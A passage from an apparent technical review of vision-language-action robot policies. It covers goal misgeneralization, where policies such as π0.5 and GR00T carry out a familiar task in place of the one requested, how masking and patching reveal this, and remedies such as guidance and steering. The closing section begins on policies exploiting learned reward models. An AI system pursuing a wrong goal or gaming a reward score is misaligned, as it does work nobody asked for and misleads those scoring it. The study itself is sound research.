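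The other two policies failed differently. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object, so it was correct when the instruction said "top", or when it said "red" and the red object was on top. π0.5 was closer to chance and often stopped early. The paper suggests that the word and the image pushed it toward opposite movements, which cancelled out. If so, π0.5's failure in this task would be poor evidence of any particular wrong goal, unlike GR00T's, which is strong evidence of one.

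Another test in the same paper involved the order of steps. The training recordings showed a burger being packed first, followed by either fries or a drink. When the instruction asked for fries and then a drink, GR00T succeeded in 15% of trials, π0.5 in 5% and Being-H0.5 in 0%, and the policies tended to start with the burger. A third test replaced a red apple with a red block in the same position. π0.5 did not take the block in 85% of trials, so it does not always grasp whatever is in the familiar place.

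### Sound intentions and faulty execution

Fang, Zhang and colleagues found that policies often have sensible intentions but execute them poorly, which appears to contradict all this. Their benchmark, INT-ACT, counts a policy as having the right intention if the gripper comes within a small distance of the correct object at any time, and separately records whether the robot grasps that object and whether it completes the task. A version of π0 fine-tuned on BridgeV2, a large collection of robot recordings, had the right intention in 84.5% of rollouts on average, grasped the object in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%, which suggests that capability failures are the larger problem.

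The disagreement arises partly because most INT-ACT scenes contain only the object to move and its destination. With no other task available, a policy that ignored most of the instruction could still go to the right object. The intention measure is also lenient, because it counts passing near an object. Policies can still fail it, though. Octo, an older type of robot policy without a pretrained VLM, met it in only 31.5% or 41.5% of rollouts, depending on the model's size.

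INT-ACT's harder scenes look more like LIBERO-CF. Adding distracting objects left π0's intention score at 82.9%, and describing the target indirectly left it at 89.5%. Doing both lowered it to 38.9%. For example, π0 began to move the wrong object much more often when the instruction asked for a rabbit's favourite vegetable instead of naming the carrot and a toy rabbit stood on the table. In another example, an orange beside a carton of orange juice misled all the policies.

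The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Policies tend to choose correctly when only one object is a sensible target, and their lack of skill then limits them. When the scene also contains a familiar or similarly named alternative, they often choose that instead. In LIBERO-CF, π0.5 had both problems. It went to the old object in most rollouts and often fumbled the new one when it reached it.

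### How much depends on the training data

Most of the evidence for shortcuts comes from policies fine-tuned on LIBERO's narrow data, including the evidence from LIBERO-CF, LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus, LangGap and the comparison of six policies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues object in *LIBERO-X* that such benchmarks often test ready-made policies whose training data gave them no chance to learn anything more general.

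Their own benchmark supplies new training data with about six tasks per scene, 600 in all. Its tests get harder in five steps. The third step both swaps target objects with distractors and adds irrelevant objects, so a drop in success there has more than one possible cause.

Like the INT-ACT and coffee-making results, those in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* do not depend on LIBERO's data. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) studied a simpler task, training policies to grasp a named object in simulated scenes with five objects. When each object was confined to a small area, as in LIBERO, SmolVLA succeeded in 90% of rollouts. When objects could be anywhere on the table in both training and testing, it succeeded in only 2%, even after 100,000 demonstrations. Random placement prevents a policy from inferring an object's position from its name, but this alone did not teach SmolVLA to find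 the object.

SmolVLA grasped an object of any kind in only 12% of those rollouts, so that 2% does not show a wrong goal. Another experiment in the study gives better evidence of one. The table had five areas, and each object appeared in three of them during training. When an object was in one of its three familiar areas, SmolVLA ended up beside it in every rollout and grasped it successfully in 44%. When the object was in one of the other two, SmolVLA ended up beside it in 2% of rollouts and never succeeded, though it still grasped something in 31%.

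Picking an area at random would have been right about 20% of the time. SmolVLA did much worse, which suggests that it had learned both where each object usually stood and where it never did. Its training data showed each object in several places, so this kind of shortcut is not limited to data as narrow as LIBERO's. But all these results come from policies fine-tuned on a limited set of tasks, and may not apply to a policy such as π0.7, which was trained on far more varied data.

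### What a correct movement can prove

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* argues that tests of behaviour give credit for competent movement without confirming the reasoning behind it. As policies produce smoother actions, they can more easily appear to understand the physical scene, but it remains difficult to verify that they are reasoning about it. GR00T's results support this, since it would have appeared to follow instructions perfectly if the researchers had tested only "top" and "bottom".

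The objection applies more to successes than to failures. A correct movement rules out only the shortcuts that would have led the robot somewhere else in that test. If a policy repeatedly completes a task that wasn't requested, its behaviour fits another goal. This meets the behavioural definition of a wrong goal, provided that the policy could have done the requested task.

It is harder to tell from behaviour why a policy fails, and therefore how to fix it. If the arm returns to the butter's old place, the policy may have failed to find the butter in the image, or it may have found the butter and gone to the old place anyway. Zhang and colleagues could tell these cases apart only by measuring what the network attended to and blocking some of its internal connections.

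## How the instruction is overridden inside the network

A policy that cannot find the butter it was told to fetch needs better vision and language. If it has found the butter but still sends the arm to the old place, what controls the arm needs to change. Researchers try to distinguish these failures by reading the network's internal activations, mapping its attention, and blocking or replacing parts of its computation.

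### Reading the request from the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the requested object, from a network's activations. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of Nvidia's policy. In each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes, they requested each of six visible objects. The policies mostly went for the scene's usual object, but the probes identified the requested one almost perfectly, before and after fine-tuning.

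So fine-tuning had not erased the request. The result is little evidence of whether the policies had found the object, because the probes used activations at the instruction's tokens. The object's name is part of the input there, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the word.

A probe can also read information that doesn't affect the robot's movement. Researchers train the probe to pick out one signal, but the action expert learns only to predict the demonstrated actions. If the scene was enough to predict them, the action expert never had to use the signal during training. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that a probe could identify the category of a prompt, such as normal or negated, with over 99% accuracy, even where the prompt hardly changed the robot's behaviour. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30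 rollouts. Unused information can also be harmless. After Gerigk and colleagues trained policies to stop following a misleading visual cue, probes could still read the cue's task from the image features.

Chen and colleagues examined 45 LIBERO-Goal rollouts in which a changed instruction had made π0.5 do a familiar task other than the one requested. For the same camera image, they computed the internal state that the action expert would read from the VLM under each of the ten training instructions, then ranked these states by their similarity to the state under the changed instruction. The task that the robot carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases, compared with 22 when they ranked the instructions by wording alone. In these failures, the VLM's internal state often already resembled its state for the wrong task before the action expert used it.

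### Attention from a name to an object

In these networks, attention gives each token a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and an attention map shows the weights. If the tokens for "butter" give a high weight to the image patches that show butter, the network has probably linked the name to the object.

Zhang and colleagues moved nine objects in LIBERO scenes and measured the attention from each object's name to the image patches showing that object in its new position. They repeated the measurement with another object's name in the instruction. A value of 1 means these patches received as much attention as the average patch.

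| Policy | Object's own name | Another object's name |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Attention clearly followed the moved object only in π0.5. When the wine bottle moved, for example, the share of attention from its name to the new location rose from 0% to 30%. PaliGemma, the VLM behind all three π policies, shows the same pattern before any robot training, so π0 and π0-FAST probably lost this pattern during robot training. π0's failures may therefore begin with not locating the object. π0.5 usually seems to locate it, but the arm still goes to the old location.

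The link varies between objects even within π0.5. In all ten images that Zhang and colleagues checked, the patches showing the BBQ sauce received more attention under some other object's name than under its own. In Jiang and colleagues' example of misplaced attention, π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce after the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. That example may not represent how π0.5 handles other objects.

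Attention from the action tokens fades as the gripper gets further from the requested object, especially in the wrist camera's image, while attention from the object's name stays high. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be why policies adjust to small displacements but not to large ones.

The amount of attention the instruction receives is a poor guide to how much it controls the arm. Jiang and colleagues estimated how much of the information entering π0.5's action expert came from the instruction's tokens. The share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, about 2% in the RoboTwin simulator and 10% on a real robot, and they describe the instruction's contribution as weak. But the LIBERO share is large for one sentence, given that each camera image supplies 256 tokens. The estimate also leaves out whatever the instruction contributes through the image tokens, which can attend to the instruction in π0.5.

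To test whether changing the amount of attention would help, Gerigk and colleagues penalized attention to images during training. By their measure, language then accounted for over 90% of the influence on the action representations. The penalty worked for SmolVLA, but when they swapped the camera angles between tasks, π0 still took the scene shortcut in 68% of rollouts and π0.5 in 79%.

### Cutting one route at a time

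Masking tests whether the robot's behaviour depends on a particular route through the network. Researchers set selected attention weights to zero, so that one group of tokens cannot attend to another, and run the policy as usual. In π0.5, the action tokens can attend to the instruction directly, or to image tokens that have already attended to it. The route through the image tokens lets the network match an object's name in the instruction to that object in the current scene.

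Zhang and colleagues cut each route in the test where the requested object has swapped places with another. If π0.5 located the object but did not use its location, cutting the route through the image tokens would change nothing. If the direct route helped the arm find the object, cutting it would reduce correct reaches. The table gives the results for 200 rollouts per condition.

| Route cut | First closed on the moved object | First closed at its old place | Completed the task |
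|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image tokens | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(The first column leaves out correct reaches in two of the five tasks, where the swap put the object in another place familiar from training. The last column counts all five tasks, so it can be higher.)

The two cuts had opposite effects, so the same instruction was directing the arm toward two different places. It directed the arm to the object through the image tokens and to the object's old place through the direct route, which usually had the stronger effect. The extra reaches after the direct cut depended on the image route, because they almost disappeared when the researchers cut both.

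The direct cut raised π0.5's successes from 15 to 81 without retraining, so the policy could already fetch many of the objects it had been missing. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires this kind of existing ability, and the result is some of the best evidence that π0.5's failures are not just a lack of skill.

In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 rollouts with the direct route cut. In a repeat with 250 rollouts, it reached the correct object 249 times without the direct route and 213 times without the image route. Either route is usually enough when the object is in its training position, because both send the robot to the same place.

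To find out what the direct route carries, Zhang and colleagues gave the action tokens a different instruction from the image tokens. In one task, the image tokens received a request for orange juice. When the action tokens received a request for a second object, the gripper first closed at that object's old place in 16 of 50 rollouts. It never did so when they received the orange juice request or no instruction. In a task with alphabet soup, the gripper went to the soup's old place in 29 of 50 rollouts when the action tokens received the soup request, and in 9 when they received another request or none. The direct route can therefore select a remembered place, but the researchers tried only two tasks, and in each only one of the two instructions had a consistent effect.

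The direct route does not explain every error. With both routes cut, the action tokens received nothing from the instruction, yet the gripper still closed at the old place in 86 of 200 rollouts. That is also where the arm would go for the scene's usual task, so π0.5 probably has a scene shortcut as well as the instruction shortcut.

π0 responded differently. With its direct route cut, it closed at the old place in 198 of 200 rollouts, compared with 197 before. Cutting the image route lowered this to 126, with most of the other rollouts ending at a second familiar place. In π0, the route through the image tokens thus seems to carry a remembered place too, instead of the object's current position. Neither cut revealed a hidden ability to find the moved object, so π0's failures could still be capability failures.

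### What a mask can prove

*VLA-Trace* applied similar masks on the standard LIBERO test, where the objects are in their usual places. Each figure is the success rate over 200 rollouts.

| Policy | Connection blocked | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Action tokens reading text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Image and text tokens reading each other | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
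| π0.5 | Both of the above | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | Action tokens reading images | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | Action tokens reading text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | Action tokens reading images | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

On three suites, π0.5 hardly needed direct access to the text, which agrees with the 199 of 200 in the original scenes. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, its performance fell to about chance when the image and text tokens could not attend to each other. The action tokens could still attend to the instruction, but that was not enough to choose the right task.

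The LIBERO-Long column shows that a drop in success can be misleading. Hiding the text from the action tokens reduced success to 39.0%, but also separating the images from the text, which removes more information, raised it to 71.5%. The text tokens include a start marker and a line break as well as the instruction. Hiding only the instruction lowered success by an average of 1.3 percentage points over the four suites, so most of the drop on LIBERO-Long probably came from hiding the other tokens. A network can depend on tokens that carry no meaning, and blocking them puts it in a state that did not occur in training.

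An improvement under a mask is stronger evidence than a failure, because general disruption could easily reduce correct reaches but is unlikely to raise them from 29 to 64. The fall from 29 to 0 is more open to doubt, although general disruption is unlikely to explain it either. With the same route cut, π0.5 still reached the object in 213 of 250 rollouts in the original scenes.

OpenVLA's collapse to 0% without text does not show that it follows instructions better than π0.5. Its input places the image before the text, and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the image tokens never receive the instruction. The two can first combine in the text tokens, and masking those tokens also hides any image information they have gathered. *VLA-Trace* notes that masking shows that a route is necessary under one particular intervention, but that other methods are needed to show that a representation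 is sufficient to produce a behaviour.

### Where a visual cue takes over

Masking one layer at a time can show where in the network a shortcut arises. Gerigk and colleagues did this for the scene shortcut in their camera-angle experiment. With the angles swapped, they measured whether the action tokens' final activations *h* were closer to their usual average for the requested task or for the task that matched the angle. They call the result the action margin:

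$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}$$

c_task is the average for the requested task, and c_cue is the average for the task that the camera angle suggests. A positive margin means the policy is closer to following the camera angle than the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues computed the margin from the first camera frame, without moving the robot. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the policy took the shortcut.

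They then blocked the action tokens' access to images, language or other inputs at each layer and recorded how the margin changed. In π0, SmolVLA and a SmolVLA variant with an older VLM, visual information pushed the activations towards the misleading angle in the early layers. In SmolVLA, language pushed them back in later layers. This correction was weak or reversed in the policies that took the shortcut more often.

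Language corrected the error caused by a wrong camera angle, whereas direct access to the instruction made π0.5's errors worse when objects had moved. A wrong camera angle conflicts with the instruction, so paying more attention to the words helps. When an object has moved, the words themselves can make the policy recall the wrong place.

### Copying activations between rollouts

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. If the robot's behaviour changes to match the source run, the copied activations were enough to cause the change. Chen and colleagues replaced everything that π0.5's action expert reads from the VLM with the state from the start of another task. The gripper then ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none in the controls. With GR00T N1.7, this happened in 121 of 200 rollouts. Neither policy completed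 the other task. The copied state contained the other task's image as well as its instruction, and it replaced the live camera view, so the test does not isolate the instruction's effect.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) separates the name of an object from its location by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose that in the first run the robot has to pick up an apple on the left, with a banana on the right. In the second run, the objects have traded places and the instruction asks for the banana, so both runs call for a reach to the left. Copying the early activations for the word "banana" from the second run into the first sent the arm right, toward the banana. Copying what the action expert reads from the VLM did not change the arm's direction. The early activations therefore specify which object to pick up, and the action expert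 receives a location.

The paper found this progression in π0.5 and two other policies, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In all three, the action expert gets most of the location information from a band of one to three adjacent layers. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the image tokens cannot attend to the instruction, so the location of the requested object forms in the text tokens, while π0.5 stores it in both image and text tokens. The text tokens can therefore hold an object's current location, and a direct route from text to action need not be a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues tested a π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, where remembering an object's position worked as well as finding it, which may be why the direct route in their tests favoured the object's old position. The patching tests covered only 13 pairs of objects in two positions, at the start of each rollout.

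Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5 doing one task, then replayed its action-token activations at layers 16 and 17 of the action expert while the robot faced another task. Excluding steps that were too close to call, the robot's actions resembled the recorded task's more than the current task's 99.6% of the time. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA, 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 99.8% for X-VLA, though 60% of X-VLA's steps were too close to call.

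The researchers conclude that the policies store movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. But π0.5's action expert has only 18 layers, so replacing the activations at layers 16 and 17 comes close to replaying the recorded movement, which would end in its original place. In tests with the replay, a physical arm reached for the recorded position in all 50 trials after the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm. Without the replay, the same policy moved the arm to the object's new position.

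## Methods that make policies follow instructions more closely

π0.5 fetched many objects it had been missing once researchers cut the direct route from instruction to action, so a policy can sometimes behave better without learning new skills. The proposed remedies change the demonstrations, the training or the computation that runs while the robot moves. Most of them give the instruction more influence, which helps against the scene shortcut but can make the instruction shortcut worse.

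### Adding other tasks in the same scene

If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, the instruction adds no information there. One remedy is to record demonstrations of other tasks in that scene, and even a few can help considerably. Fang, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for a real arm on 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene, plus zero, one or two of each alternative, such as taking the left cup instead of the middle one. Across four alternative tasks, the policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one each and 22 with two each. The policy already had extensive robot training, so the new demonstrations probably taught it when to use skills it had.

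Recording demonstrations is expensive, so some researchers generate new ones from existing recordings. In CAST (2025), Glossop and colleagues use a VLM to suggest other instructions that would have made sense at the same moment in a recording. Each new instruction also needs a matching movement, because relabelling a recording of someone fetching butter as "fetch the soup" would teach the policy to bring butter when asked for soup. Glossop and colleagues worked on robot navigation, where a movement such as a left turn is easier to synthesize than the grasps needed for manipulation.

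### Learning to move before learning the words

BayesVLA, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, splits the policy into two factors using Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid v,\ell) \;\propto\; p(a \mid v)\, L(\ell \mid v,a)$$

The factor *p* is the probability of a movement given the camera image *v*, and *L* measures how well the instruction ℓ fits that movement. A ready-made grasping model proposes grasps for the objects on the table, and a small network scores each against the instruction. A separate generator produces the movement after the grasp. It first learns from images alone, and the researchers then freeze most of it and train new layers that add the instruction as an input.

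They argue that the frozen part already predicts as well as it can from images alone, so the new layers can reduce the loss further only by using the instruction. But the new layers also receive image features, so they could reduce the loss by making better use of the image.

*APT*, by some of the same researchers, also starts by training on images alone but keeps less of the network frozen. In the first stage, the action expert learns while the VLM is frozen. The researchers then insert a new layer after each existing one, add the instruction to the input and train the whole network, including the VLM. The table compares both methods with π0.5 on a simulated pick-and-place test.

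| Success rate | BayesVLA | π0.5 in the BayesVLA paper | π0.5 in *APT* | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 84% | 48% | 84% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 56% | 38% | 70% | 84% |
| Unfamiliar containers | 60% | 40% | 86% | 92% |
| Unfamiliar objects and surroundings | 46% | 32% | 50% | 58% |

The two papers describe the same four conditions but report very different results for π0.5. BayesVLA does much better than the first set of π0.5 results but no better than the second, so its advantage may come from a poorly tuned π0.5 baseline. APT does better than both sets of π0.5 results. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16. The early image-only stage helped less in a network built like π0 than in APT's own design.

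π0.5 relies on knowledge insulation, which stops the action expert's training signal from altering the VLM. *APT* tested a version of this without the image-only stage. Compared with ordinary joint training, success rose from 34% to 40% with unfamiliar objects and surroundings but fell from 66% to 40% with unfamiliar containers. However, this version left the VLM completely unchanged. In π0.5, the VLM also learns from robot actions written as tokens and from ordinary image-and-text data, so the test says little about the full method.

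### Rewarding the policy for using the instruction

LangForce, from Lian and colleagues, adds a term to the training objective that is meant to reward movements that reveal the instruction:

$$\log p(\ell \mid v,a) - \log p(\ell \mid v)$$

The difference is positive when the instruction is easier to guess from the scene and the movement together than from the scene alone.

In LangForce, Lian and colleagues add 64 tokens to the VLM, and the action expert receives information only through them. During training, the VLM processes each example twice, first with these tokens before the instruction and then with them after it. An added term in the training objective rewards the VLM for predicting the instruction from the image and the tokens in the first pass. But in that pass the tokens receive information only from the image, so they cannot add anything about the instruction that the image lacks.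 The term may therefore work for a different reason, such as giving the VLM more practice with language. Lian and colleagues found that a policy trained without the term answered a maths problem with gibberish, while the LangForce policy could still solve it.

Whatever the reason, LangForce raised the policy's success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training recordings. The extra tokens alone accounted for 2.3 points of that gain. On a real arm moving four kinds of vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. With a block of an unfamiliar colour, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 for the same design without LangForce and 7 for π0.5.

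*APT* tested LangForce on LIBERO-PRO and found a trade-off. When the instruction named a different object in an unchanged scene, LangForce averaged 21% success and π0.5 averaged about 1%. When objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce averaged 7% and π0.5 averaged 21%. The paper suggests that LangForce relies too heavily on language and neglects the visual cues it needs when objects move. A stronger instruction shortcut would produce this pattern, but success rates cannot confirm it because they do not show where the arm went.

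APT averaged 28% and 27% on the two tests when the VLM was also trained. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking with swapped objects, where APT scored 18.8% and π0.5 scored 31.7%. They left out the long tasks, but that doesn't explain the reversal, so it is unclear whether APT helps when objects move.

### Making visual cues unreliable during training

Task scrubbing, by Gerigk and colleagues, instead changes the policy's image features. A small classifier learns to predict the task from these features. Its training signal is reversed before it reaches the vision part of the network, which therefore learns to make the task harder to predict. Because the two are trained against each other, the features keep changing while the instruction stays the same, so the action expert cannot depend on the features to identify the task.

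The table gives averages before and after scrubbing, over three training runs, in the researchers' experiments with swapped camera angles and background colours.

| Policy and cue | Success, cues swapped | Shortcut rate, cues swapped | Success, familiar cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, camera angle | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0, camera angle | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5, camera angle | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
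| π0, background colour | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| π0.5, background colour | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |

Scrubbing worked well on SmolVLA and π0. With the camera-angle cue, one of the three π0.5 runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time, and π0.5 became much worse at the familiar tasks. On a real robot arm, where a towel and the cup's colour were cues to the task, scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success rate from 47.5% to 92.5%.

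These results may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the scrubbing strength for each policy partly by its success with swapped cues. A developer who doesn't know which cue will mislead the policy can't tune the strength that way. The method also needs a label for every task, and Gerigk and colleagues tested it only with two tasks at a time. Following the words was always correct in these tests, so they could not reveal whether scrubbing had strengthened a shortcut based on the instruction.

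### Amplifying the instruction at run time

Guidance leaves the trained policy unchanged. Fang, Feng and colleagues adapted their version, Counterfactual Action Guidance, from a technique used in image generators. It predicts each action chunk with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + w\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Setting *w* = 1 gives the ordinary policy. A larger *w* pushes the action further in the direction the instruction already moved it.

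Suppose the soup is 10 cm to the gripper's right, the butter is 10 cm to its left, and people usually fetched the soup in this scene. Count movement to the right as positive. Without an instruction, the policy would move the gripper 4 cm right. When asked for butter it moves 1 cm right, so the instruction has shifted the movement by 3 cm in the correct direction, but not by enough. Guidance with *w* = 3 gives

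$$4 + 3\,(1-4) = -5$$

and the gripper moves 5 cm toward the butter. With *w* = 1.5 it would move only half a centimetre left. But if the policy had already followed the instruction and moved 5 cm left, *w* = 3 would send it 23 cm left, far past the butter. Fang, Feng and colleagues similarly found that stronger guidance reduces shortcuts but eventually makes the movements inaccurate. They settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which otherwise responds very little to instructions.

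The prediction without an instruction can come from the same policy with the text removed, which requires no training, or from a second policy trained only on images. The table gives results for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF.

| | No guidance | Guidance, same policy | Guidance, image-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched the new object | 30.8% | 40.5% | 46.3% |
| Completed the new task | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
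| Completed the old task | 60.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |

Guidance with the image-only policy stopped many rollouts from completing the old task, but few completed the new one instead. The share that completed neither rose from at least 26% to at least 42%. The pattern was even clearer for π0, whose rate on the old task fell from 45.0% to 25.8% while its success on the new one rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%. Guidance can therefore remove much of the evidence of a wrong goal without producing the right behaviour. Some of the remaining failures are probably capability failures, and others may occur because guidance makes the movements less accurate.

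Results were better in real-robot tests, where average success rose by 17.2 percentage points. The largest gain, 36.7 points, was in a scene where the robot had to take the same cup to different destinations.

Image generators usually train one network to predict both with and without the text by randomly hiding the text during training. With this method, π0.5's success on the LIBERO-CF tasks that ask for background objects fell from 24.4% without guidance to 3.7%, and the policy completed the old task in 86.5% of rollouts. The policy seems to have learned to act without the instruction because it was sometimes hidden during training.

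### When a stronger instruction favours the wrong place

Guidance is based on the assumption that the instruction pushes the arm in the right direction but too weakly, which does not always hold in π0.5. Masking showed that the instruction can push the arm toward the named object through the image tokens and toward that object's old place through the direct route.

In another simplified example, the butter has moved to the left and the soup is now where the butter was, on the right. Without an instruction, the gripper stays still. With one, the image route contributes 1 cm to the left and the direct route 5 cm to the right, so the policy moves the gripper 4 cm to the right. Guidance with *w* = 1.5 increases this to 6 cm, which brings the gripper closer to the soup.

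Zhang and colleagues observed this when they swapped the alphabet soup with the butter. π0.5 reached the soup in 21 of 50 rollouts without guidance and in only 5 with it. Most of the other rollouts ended at the butter, which was now where the soup had been. Guidance helped with the orange juice, so the effect depends on which route is stronger for a given object. Across all the swap tests, guidance slightly lowered the share of rollouts that reached the requested object, from 62.6% to 61.1%. It also lowered success on the standard LIBERO test from 96.7% to 87.7%.

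Their own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, adjusts the two routes separately. At each flow-matching step, it recomputes the network's predicted shift, *v*, with each route blocked to estimate that route's contribution:

$$v_g = v - v_{\text{image route blocked}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{direct route blocked}}$$

It then uses

$$\tilde v = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. This subtracts the direct route's contribution and strengthens that of the image route. If the contributions simply add up, the gripper in the butter example moves 4 + 5 × (−1) − 5 = −6, or 6 cm toward the butter.

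In the LIBERO-Object scenes with swapped objects, π0.5 reached the requested object in 52.6% of rollouts, up from 22.0%, and its success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Correct reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. Its success rate on standard LIBERO fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

Separate adjustment works only if the policy can find the object. It did not help with the BBQ sauce, because π0.5 does not reliably link that name to the right part of the image. It would probably do little for π0, whose image pathway also seems to carry a remembered location. The policy still usually failed when objects moved more than 30 cm in LIBERO-Goal, where correct reaches rose from 24% to 50% but success rose only from 6% to 13%.

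Amplifying the whole instruction does not always strengthen the instruction shortcut. RSS, another method in the comparison, also contrasts predictions with and without the instruction, but it requires training. In LIBERO-Object scenes with swapped objects, RSS reached the requested object in 78.8% of rollouts, more than Pathway-Separated Guidance did. Training may have changed how the policy uses the instruction before the contrast amplified the instruction's effect.

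### Steering towards a supplied target

If a policy can't find the butter, a person or another model can supply the butter's position. π0.7 can receive this information in a subgoal image, but most policies don't accept subgoal images. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them in the Right Direction* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) therefore steers the robot's movement from inside the action expert, without changing the expert's weights.

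One method learns 64 small adjustments to the action expert's internal state from existing demonstrations. It selects adjustments that differ from one another and each have a consistent effect across scenes, then measures how each one moves the gripper. At run time, a person clicks on the target or a VLM points to it. The method then combines adjustments to bring the predicted gripper position closer to the target, and applies the combination at every flow-matching step.

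Trying different starting noise is much less effective, because most noise leads to the same familiar movement. In one scene where the instruction was to take the butter, the unsteered policy took another object with all 32 noise samples, while the steered policy took the butter with 26 of them. This suggests the policy could already make the right movement. Steering can only make the policy's existing movements more likely, and it leaves grasping and release to the policy.

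On 62 hard LIBERO tasks, steering raised π0.5's success rate from 5.3% to 20.6%. Much of the gain came from the exact target positions, which the simulator supplied. Moving the gripper straight to within 8 cm of the target and then handing control back to the policy gave 16.7%. On LIBERO-PRO, however, this straight-line approach did much worse than the unsteered policy, while steering did better overall, perhaps because it keeps what the policy has learned about approaching objects.

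On a real arm, with targets from clicks, direction keys or a VLM, steering raised the score from 32% to 79%, counting partial successes as half. But steering needs a correct target. If a VLM mistakes the soup for the butter, steering will send the arm to the soup, and the error will be in the target, not the policy. Steering can also lower success when it isn't needed. When only the instruction's wording had changed, π0.5 succeeded in 96.4% of rollouts without steering and 84.1% with it, even though the target was correct.

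### What the methods require

| Method | What it needs | Extra work at run time | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks per scene | New recordings or generated movements | None | Remembered places, unless objects also move |
| LangForce | Retraining with two passes per example | None | Moved objects |
| APT | Retraining in two stages | None | Conflicting results for moved objects |
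| Task scrubbing | Retraining with task labels | None | Unreliable on π0.5 |
| Counterfactual Action Guidance | Nothing, or a second policy trained on images | A second prediction per chunk | Can strengthen the instruction shortcut |
| Pathway-Separated Guidance | Separate routes through the network | Two extra action-expert evaluations per step | Objects the policy can't find |
| Steering towards a target | The target's position | A search for the right adjustments | Wrong targets and poor grasps |

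The run-time overhead is modest. Fang, Feng and colleagues measured 80 milliseconds per action chunk for π0.5 alone and about 130 with guidance, though using a separate image-only policy nearly doubles the memory required. Gökmen and colleagues measured an increase from 0.15 to 0.52 seconds per chunk on a consumer graphics card.

None of the guidance methods makes π0.5 reliable on LIBERO-CF. The best result on the full benchmark is 21.7%, from guidance with an image-only policy. On the three groups of tasks that Zhang and colleagues repeated, that method reached 19.0% and Pathway-Separated Guidance reached 18.2%, compared with 12.3% for π0.5 alone.

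Combining remedies may work better than using any one alone. In the real-arm trials with two added demonstrations of each alternative task, guidance raised the number of successes from 22 to 30 out of 40. With one added demonstration of each, guidance raised the number from 8 to 20, close to the 22 reached with two demonstrations and no guidance.

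## Learned reward models and how policies exploit them

Demonstrations rarely include the mistakes that a policy makes when it runs on its own. Reinforcement learning lets a robot learn from those mistakes, but every attempt needs a score. When a physical robot practises, there is no simulator to confirm that the butter is in the basket, and people are too slow to watch thousands of attempts. Developers therefore increasingly train neural networks to do the scoring. If such a network gives a high score for moving the soup when the instruction was to move the butter, practice can make the robot better at moving the soup.

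### Where the score comes from

In simulation, the program can check goal conditions directly, as LIBERO does. Developers can write similar checks for a physical robot, but each task needs its own, and the checks tend to be fragile. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) mentions one that detects a successful placement by tracking coloured pixels in part of the camera image.

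People can instead label each attempt as a success or a failure. Physical Intelligence used such labels to train $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a later relative of π0.5 that practised folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, turn the label into a reward for every step:

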